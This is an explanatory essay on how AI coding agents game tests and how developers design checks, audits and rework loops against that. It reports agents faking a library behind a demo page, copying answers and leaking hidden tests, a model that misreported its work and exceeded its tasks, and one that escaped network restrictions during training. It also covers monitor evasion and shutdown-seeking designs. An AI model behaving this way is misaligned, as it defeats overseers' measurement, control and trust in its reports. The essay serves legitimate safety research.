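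To confirm that parts of a library were unused, the researchers replaced them with no-ops (code that does nothing) and reran the tests. In one GPT run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the page could not have been relying on the library. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29 tests, 12 failed after the replacement. All twelve library functions that the researchers had classed as unused proved to be unused.

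One GPT run put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library, though its closing message listed implemented features including sorting, selection and resizing. In another run, the agent said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the software that runs the tests).

If access to the tests made no difference, there would be only about a 2.5 percent chance that all seven affected runs were among the twelve with access. But the comparison isn't entirely clean, because only the agents that ran the tests had a second place to put the code. The tests need a demo page, so those agents built one. The agents without access didn't, and the researchers had to write pages for them afterwards. The warning clearly didn't stop GPT, and three runs per condition are too few to show whether it helped Claude, especially since the researchers changed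 other instructions along with it.

Ma and colleagues avoid calling this cheating or reward hacking, because the tests are accurate and a correct library would pass them all. It is still reward gaming in the usual sense, because the request was for a working library. The tests all check what the table does, and none checks where the code is kept. A thousand more tests run through the same demo page would also have missed the problem, but the no-op revealed it immediately.

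Withholding the tests would be a poor remedy, because the agents without them missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests, each adding to code that either agents or people had written. When the tests for earlier requests were visible, results improved by 4 to 5 percentage points on both kinds of code for the two models with reliable data. The tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed.

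Agents can write their own tests, but these often miss the problems the agent itself overlooks. In Ma's experiment, the agents without access wrote small tests that never tried the table in a browser. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures whether such tests can detect broken code. In one task, the researchers replaced the body of an email-processing function with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where zero was the right answer, so the broken function passed. The researchers found that agents tend to test what a function should do and neglect what it should not do or should leave unchanged. The 900 tests for the C compiler had much the same weakness.

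### Why hidden tests did less well elsewhere

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little, although SpecBench makes them look very valuable. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming contest problems, along with a file of test cases and the script that runs them. An agent could therefore cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

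The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the published percentages imply that nine solutions passed all the visible cases but failed at least one hidden case. Two of the nine contained copied answers, and three used shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that each failed one hidden case, for example by running too slowly. Three other shortcuts, all from Claude Code, passed every hidden case.

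A language model that read the problem and the finished code did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution by Codex or Claude and missed no known case of gaming. The evidence is thin, though, because only 12 of the 308 solutions used to compare judges were cases of gaming, and the published rates suggest that about four of those came from problems with sound tests. Catching all four is compatible with a true miss rate of around 50 percent. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only solutions that an automatic detector had flagged, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably not have been counted.

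The different sources of the hidden tests help reconcile the two results. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible ones. Such a sample catches an agent that has memorised the visible answers. But people or programs had to create that pool, and a shortcut that works on nearly all of it will usually pass the hidden sample too. If a shortcut gives the right answer to 95 percent of the pool, it passes ten random hidden cases about 60 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made their hidden tests different from the visible ones to find failures that the visible tests were unlikely to reveal.

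Programs for contest problems are also short enough for a judge to read in full. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large codebases, citing *ImpossibleBench*, another test of coding agents, where judges did much worse on real software projects than on contest problems. Nobody has shown that a judge can do as well on a 110,000-line kernel. A judge might have noticed that the 1,758-line file was missing the library if asked to look for a missing library.

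The two studies also count different things, so they disagree less about blatant cheating than their headline results suggest. Copied answers and edited tests were rare in *EvilGenie*, and deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. Most of the large gaps in SpecBench came from code that handled features separately, which *EvilGenie* would often have classed as an honest but incorrect solution.

### Tests that reject correct work

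A hand-written check can also fail a good solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems based on real bugs in open-source software. Hidden tests check an agent's fix, and the original programmers wrote many of these tests for their own fix. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further review of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them.

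In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. In one of these problems, the original programmers had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

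OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure can't be applied to the whole set. Still, it amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the 500. A developer who treated every failure as the agent's fault would have misjudged a lot of good work. Gillen's kitchen-kettle requirement has the same defect, because it rules out the forgotten thermos.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so they had probably seen them in training. An unexpected pass on an unfair test can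 therefore be a sign that the model has seen the problem before.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

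If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of the broken tests are too lenient, so incomplete repairs can pass them. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks; in the AI-assisted review, the figure was 4.1 percent. The same benchmark can therefore reject a good repair in one task and accept a bad one in another, and the overall score doesn't show either error.

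Over-strict tests also make gaming more common among the solutions that pass. Suppose an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks honestly and passes another five by cheating. With accurate tests, about 8 percent of its passes come from cheating. If the tests reject half of the honest solutions, that share rises to 14 percent, even though the agent cheats no more than before.

Coding agents may well cheat more when the tests are flawed. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex copied in expected answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude did so on three of the nine and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large, because on some of them an agent could hardly pass the tests any other way.

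### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

How evaluators treat cheating can change a measurement of an AI system's abilities by more than a factor of twenty. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate draws on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

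METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

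| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

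All three figures also assume that METR found all the cheating. If it missed some attempts, it counted them as successes, and even the lowest estimate is too high. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had put considerable effort into learning how the scorer worked.

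METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers who see a model only shortly before its release can't tell whether it has learned to do this or has really improved. METR says that telling the difference would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

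## What should be done after a check fails?

Suppose the coffee robot's motorcycle plan has failed the noise check. Unless the designers ignore the failure, they can respond in five ways. Each has a drawback and affects how much they can learn by running the same check again.

| Response | What it costs | What a later pass on the same check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | Everything the task would have gained | There is no later pass, and the check stays fresh for another project |
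| Discard the draft and draw another | A complete new attempt each time | As much as before, if the new draft owes nothing to the result |
| Find and repair the cause | An investigation, which may reach the wrong answer | Less than before |
| Patch the symptom | Very little at first | Almost nothing |
| Retire the check and write a new one | New requirements, ideally from a new author | Almost nothing, but a pass on the new check has full value |

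Stopping permanently makes sense when no result the designers could get would justify going ahead. In the earlier calculation, ten passes out of ten left an 89 percent chance that the goal was sound, or odds of about eight to one. If a flawed plan would do more than eight times as much harm as a sound plan would do good, even ten passes out of ten aren't enough. The designers then need a stronger check as well as a better goal.

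Discarding the draft keeps the check informative. In MacDermott's example, a system that passed after blind retries had a 50 percent chance of being sound, compared with 10 percent for one trained to pass. But the designers lose whatever they could have learned from the failure. Discarding is also better suited to drafts that take little work to produce than to long training runs.

Fixing the cause of a failure is far better than patching the symptom, but designers can misjudge the cause, and the check they just used is a poor way to tell whether they have.

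A check is still worth running after it has been used, mainly because it can fail again. Suppose that after some rework, a plan for a flawed goal passes all ten requirements 80 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, while a plan for a sound goal still passes 90 percent of the time. If the goal is equally likely to be sound or flawed before the check, a pass raises the probability that it is sound only to 53 percent, but a failure raises the probability that it is flawed to 67 percent.

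Designers can also move a requirement from the checks into the goal after its check has failed. Once they have reworked the goal in response to the noise check, quietness is no longer much evidence about the plan's other qualities, so they lose little by adding it to the goal, and doing so guarantees a quiet plan.

### Forty requirements and four looks

Designers can decide in advance how to handle a failed check. If they wait until a check fails, they will be tempted to choose whatever gets the plan through. Suppose they can write 40 requirements for the coffee robot.

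1. Before they see any plan, they list ten things that could go wrong and write four different symptoms of each. If the danger is that the robot involves outsiders, the symptoms might be noise, extra people in the house, messages leaving it and money spent.
2. From each group of four, they put two requirements in the goal, one in the validation set and one in the final test. This gives 20, 10 and 10.
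3. They allow themselves three looks at the validation set and one at the final test.
4. At each look, they record the draft, the results, the suspected cause of any failure and the change they will make. They also write down what else should improve if they are right about the cause.
5. When a plan passes validation, somebody else runs the final test and reports only whether it passed.
6. If the third look or the final test fails, they abandon the goal. Any later project needs new held-back requirements.

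The prediction in the fourth step helps distinguish a repair from a patch. A designer who adds a spending limit can predict that the next plan will be not only quiet but also cheaper, and that it will leave the front door shut, while a designer who adds a rule against knocking has no basis for that prediction.

The record matters because a late pass can be much weaker evidence than an early one. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the earlier calculation (0.99 and 0.8 per requirement, and even odds at the start). Suppose also that the designers' drafts are either all sound or all flawed by the same misunderstanding, and that the results are otherwise independent.

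| When a plan first passes validation | Chance the goal is sound | Chance after it also passes the final test |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 89% | 99% |
| Second look | 47% | 88% |
| Third look | 9% | 45% |

Someone told only that the plan passed both sets would be 99 percent confident in it in every case. That would be right if the drafts were unrelated, because earlier failures would not be evidence about the draft that passed. Real drafts by one team are probably partly related.

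If the designers patch the symptom after one failure, so that the next plan is certain to pass validation, passing is no evidence that the goal is sound. The chance that the goal is sound is then only about 10 percent before the final test and 47 percent after it.

The plan could also end a project whose goal is sound. A sound goal's first plan would fail at least one of the 20 held-back requirements 18 percent of the time, and a failure on the final test would end the project. The designers could divide the 20 requirements into four separate checks of five, but passing all five in a check would raise the probability that the goal is sound only from 50 to 74 percent.

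### An agent that shuts itself down

In the procedure so far, people decide what to do after a check fails. The second half of Gillen's proposal in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* gives that decision to the agent. He wanted a scheme that could work when the agent knows about the check, and that might extend to an agent that discovers a problem halfway through a plan.

The original goal, such as hot coffee on the desk, is g, and h is the statement that g is correctly specified. The agent's goal is to achieve g if h is true and to shut down if h is false. It proceeds in four steps.

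1. It starts out unsure whether h is true.
2. It works out which plan its optimiser would produce for g alone, if that optimiser believed the plan would go straight into action with no check.
3. It uses its world model to predict whether that plan would meet the held-back requirements. This is the only evidence that may change its belief about h.
4. If the plan passes, the agent pursues g. If the plan fails, it shuts down.

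A small example shows why such an agent would run the test honestly. Suppose it values making coffee at 1 if the goal is sound, shutting down at 1 if the goal is flawed, and the wrong choice at 0. It thinks the goal is 90 percent likely to be sound. If it skips the test and makes the coffee, its expected value is 0.9. If it runs a perfectly accurate test and acts on the result, its expected value is 1. If it fakes a pass, its expected value is again 0.9, because a fake result doesn't make the goal sound.

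This works only if the agent treats h as something it can't change, like a fact of logic or a past event. If it could change h and valued shutdown at only 0.5, it would expect 0.95 from an honest test but 1 from making h true, so it would rig the result in favour of coffee. Gillen's safeguard, which he calls the escape valve, is to value shutdown more highly than the task. If shutdown is worth 2, an agent that can change h will make it false and switch itself off. This failure is harmless, although the owner gets no coffee even when the agent's goal is sound.

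A commenter doubted that the agent could be kept neutral about the test's result, because a useful agent must prefer some plans to others. If it ranks shutdown equal to a mediocre plan, it must rank a better plan above shutdown, so it may try to raise the better plan's chance of passing. Gillen replied that the agent doesn't need to be neutral. A patient may hope for a negative medical test and still not tamper with it, because the right treatment depends on the true result. The commenter thought this assumed an agent that already cares about what people want. Gillen answered that the agent needs to know the truth about h to pursue its own conditional goal.

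The example supports Gillen as long as the agent can't influence h. But he says that specifying such a belief in an advanced system's world model could be very difficult, and that the scheme requires a well-understood AI to modify. Another commenter described how the scheme might fail even if the optimiser doesn't know about the check. The optimiser might plan to edit its own source code at a particular place, and in the real system the same keystrokes might delete part of the checking code.

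Gillen also claims that the design is reflectively stable, meaning the agent would keep its goal even if it could rewrite itself. An agent judges a change to its code by its current goal. In the example, removing the test would lower what the agent achieves from 1 to 0.9, so it has no reason to remove the test. But h is part of the world model, and Gillen notes that he ignores whether the world model stays stable. If the agent later learns to represent the world differently, h may no longer mean what its designers intended.

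The agent also misses any problem that its held-back requirements don't cover. If none of them rules out taking the visitor's mug, the agent concludes that h is true and takes the mug.

### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose a more extreme approach in which an AI system's only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work from the system by blocking shutdown until it completes its tasks, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a code. If the system learns to hack before then, it will open the safe and switch itself off. The shutdown acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, so nobody has to monitor the system constantly.

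They argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, since designers could define it as computing activity falling below some level. Shutting down also ends the system's activity, whereas a system with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can always make more, or count them again, to be surer of success.

The main objection to building a system that wants to be shut down comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. Such a system has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, and could do so by behaving badly, which makes it either unsafe or useless. Goldstein and Robinson reply that each such failure ends with the system off, so designers can then adjust the obstacles to shutdown. They suggest a slow shutdown that first reduces the system's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, so that misbehaving becomes a worse way to reach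 shutdown than doing its work. They accept that this might be impossible against a superintelligent system.

That reply depends on the misbehaviour being survivable, which is plausible for their example of an image generator that produces disturbing pictures but less so for a system that controls something important. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, which would reduce the danger but leave released systems without the trip wire.

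The proposal works poorly with held-back requirements, because if failing validation leads to shutdown, a shutdown-seeking planner will try to fail, and a failure will no longer be evidence of a flawed goal. The proposal also doesn't solve the coffee problem. A robot that may switch off once coffee is on the desk will still choose motorcycle couriers, because "coffee on the desk" remains a proxy. Gillen's agent aims to shut down only if the goal is flawed, so in principle it can do its job and still give a useful warning.

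Soares and colleagues preferred an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this avoids manipulation, but think such an agent would be considerably harder to train, because the designers would have to balance the two goals exactly. Their own system, however, might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

### Rewinding the training

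AI companies today can't install a goal like Gillen's. They train a model, test it and decide what to do about the results. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a routine for doing this with systems about as capable as human experts. The bumpers, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, are largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model.

Developers would audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, the further training that shapes its behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again using what they had learned. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain publicly why alignment looks intractable. After release, they would continue to monitor the model and repeat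 the process if they found trouble.

Rewinding a model to an earlier point in training removes what it learned after that point, but the developers remember the audit. Even their first retry is therefore guided by its findings, unless they choose what to change without regard to them. Whether the rework is good depends on the change. Anthropic's examples, redesigning a reward and removing badly labelled data, could remove a cause of the failure. Teaching the model to give better answers to the audit's own questions would only patch the problem. Anthropic found signs of reward gaming on coding tasks in early versions of Claude 3.7, and adjustments to fine-tuning only partly fixed it.

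The essay acknowledges that every bounce puts some selection pressure on the bumpers. It suggests that developers with a full set of excellent bumpers might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three, a handful of repetitions could be too many. As with stacked constraints, much depends on whether the bumpers fail independently. If six bumpers each independently catch 70 percent of dangerous models, together they miss only about one in 1,370. But if 5 percent of dangerous models have a property that hides them from all six, about one in 20 gets through.

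Anthropic has two remedies for this. Researchers who know all the bumpers, or checks, can try to build a misaligned model that gets past them, though failure would be only indirect evidence of safety. Developers can also add new bumpers late in the process while keeping the old ones, which is especially valuable after many repetitions of the process.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and acted beyond its permitted tasks without asking. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety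 standards.

The failure seems to have come with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for slackening when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. A patch aimed only at the deception tests might therefore not fix whatever drives the model to finish a task by any means.

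Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI stopped the release but will keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. Because the company is reworking the model in response to the failures, tests that played no part in the retraining will matter more when it judges the next version.

OpenAI has also paused training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. On 20 September a different model, which was supposed to be working offline, got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped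 the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. A pause like this gives developers time to find the cause, but the check stays as useful as before only if they don't then train the model to avoid the alarm.

One of OpenAI's checks is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The company's policy is to keep this text from the automated graders that help set rewards in reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI later discovered that the graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs.

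After such an accident, the developer should find out how reliable the check still is. OpenAI investigated and published its evidence that the accident had not made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Outside review is useful because a company that has relied on a check has an interest in finding it undamaged.

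### Automated researchers with three kinds of test

The AI agents mentioned earlier, which developed ways to correct ten faults in language models, worked under a division much like the one in the 40-requirement plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents three to five public benchmarks per fault to optimise. They used another benchmark, hidden from the agents, as a validation set for choosing among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The audit served as a final test because they based no choices on it in these experiments.

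The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks but in a different setting. For example, the agents trained models to resist hostile instructions in text, and the hidden benchmark tested that resistance when the models were using tools. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its result, and the system froze the text so nobody could revise the explanation afterwards.

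The hidden measures were useful when the researchers let a team optimise a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On another benchmark for the same fault it closed only 2 percent of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12 percent. Three more teams each optimised one benchmark for resistance to harmful requests, and the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

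More optimisation also improved the agents' own scores more than it improved the audit results. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking.

| Method's place in the agents' ranking | Deception, audit score | Obeying planted instructions, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
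| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Low scores are safer to rely on than high ones. Almost all the gain came in the bottom half of the ranking, and for deception the best-ranked method was no better than a middling one. The experiments with gold models showed the same warning sign. The researchers point out that four methods per fault are too few to show whether the gain levelled off or only slowed.

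A monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard. A record of every look at the score makes such resubmissions easy to detect, and the researchers excluded these attempts from their results.

In later experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tested more than 50 solutions against the audit. The best scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65 percent is a proxy score, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit.

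Making the audit the goal also put pressure on the remaining constraints. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers rejected any method that clearly increased the model's refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring method got 48 points but failed this rule, and the best accepted one got 22. The accepted method's refusal rating was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because its margin of error reached down to the limit.

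### Do visible fixes hide the rest?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the best-known argument against relying on repeated repair. He argues that things will probably turn out well if developers can see what goes wrong and correct it, so the dangerous cases are mainly those in which this process fails. It can fail because an AI system becomes powerful too quickly or deceives its developers. It can also fail because people fix the problems they can see, and selecting for systems without visible problems also selects for systems whose problems are hidden.

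Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the developers' tests can reveal 80 of them. If the developers repair all 80, the model has 20 faults left, none of which the tests can reveal. If a quarter of the repairs only hide a fault from the tests, 40 faults remain. The model is still better than it was, and it now passes every test. But it may do more harm, because the developers will release this version, while they held back the original because it failed the tests.

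*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither they nor people notice, even if the agents don't sabotage the work. The developers would then be confident in a misaligned system, which is worse than knowing they hadn't found a solution.

Anthropic argues for iterating anyway, because a theory that could predict whether a training method will work may take many years, and competition makes it unlikely that developers will wait. It also claims that essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment so far was clearly beyond what thorough testing could have caught, and that the cases found usually came from understandable mistakes in training. That record is encouraging, but it leaves out any problems that no one has found. Anthropic expects iteration to become less reliable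 once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

If visible and hidden faults share causes, repairing the cause of a visible fault also removes some hidden ones, and the 20 will shrink along with the 80. Chen's results give some evidence of shared causes, since methods that improved several benchmarks at once also did well on the hidden ones. But somebody had to know about a fault to write the hidden benchmark for it. For faults that nobody has thought of, developers can still limit the number of repairs and add new checks late, preferably from people who did not work on the earlier ones.
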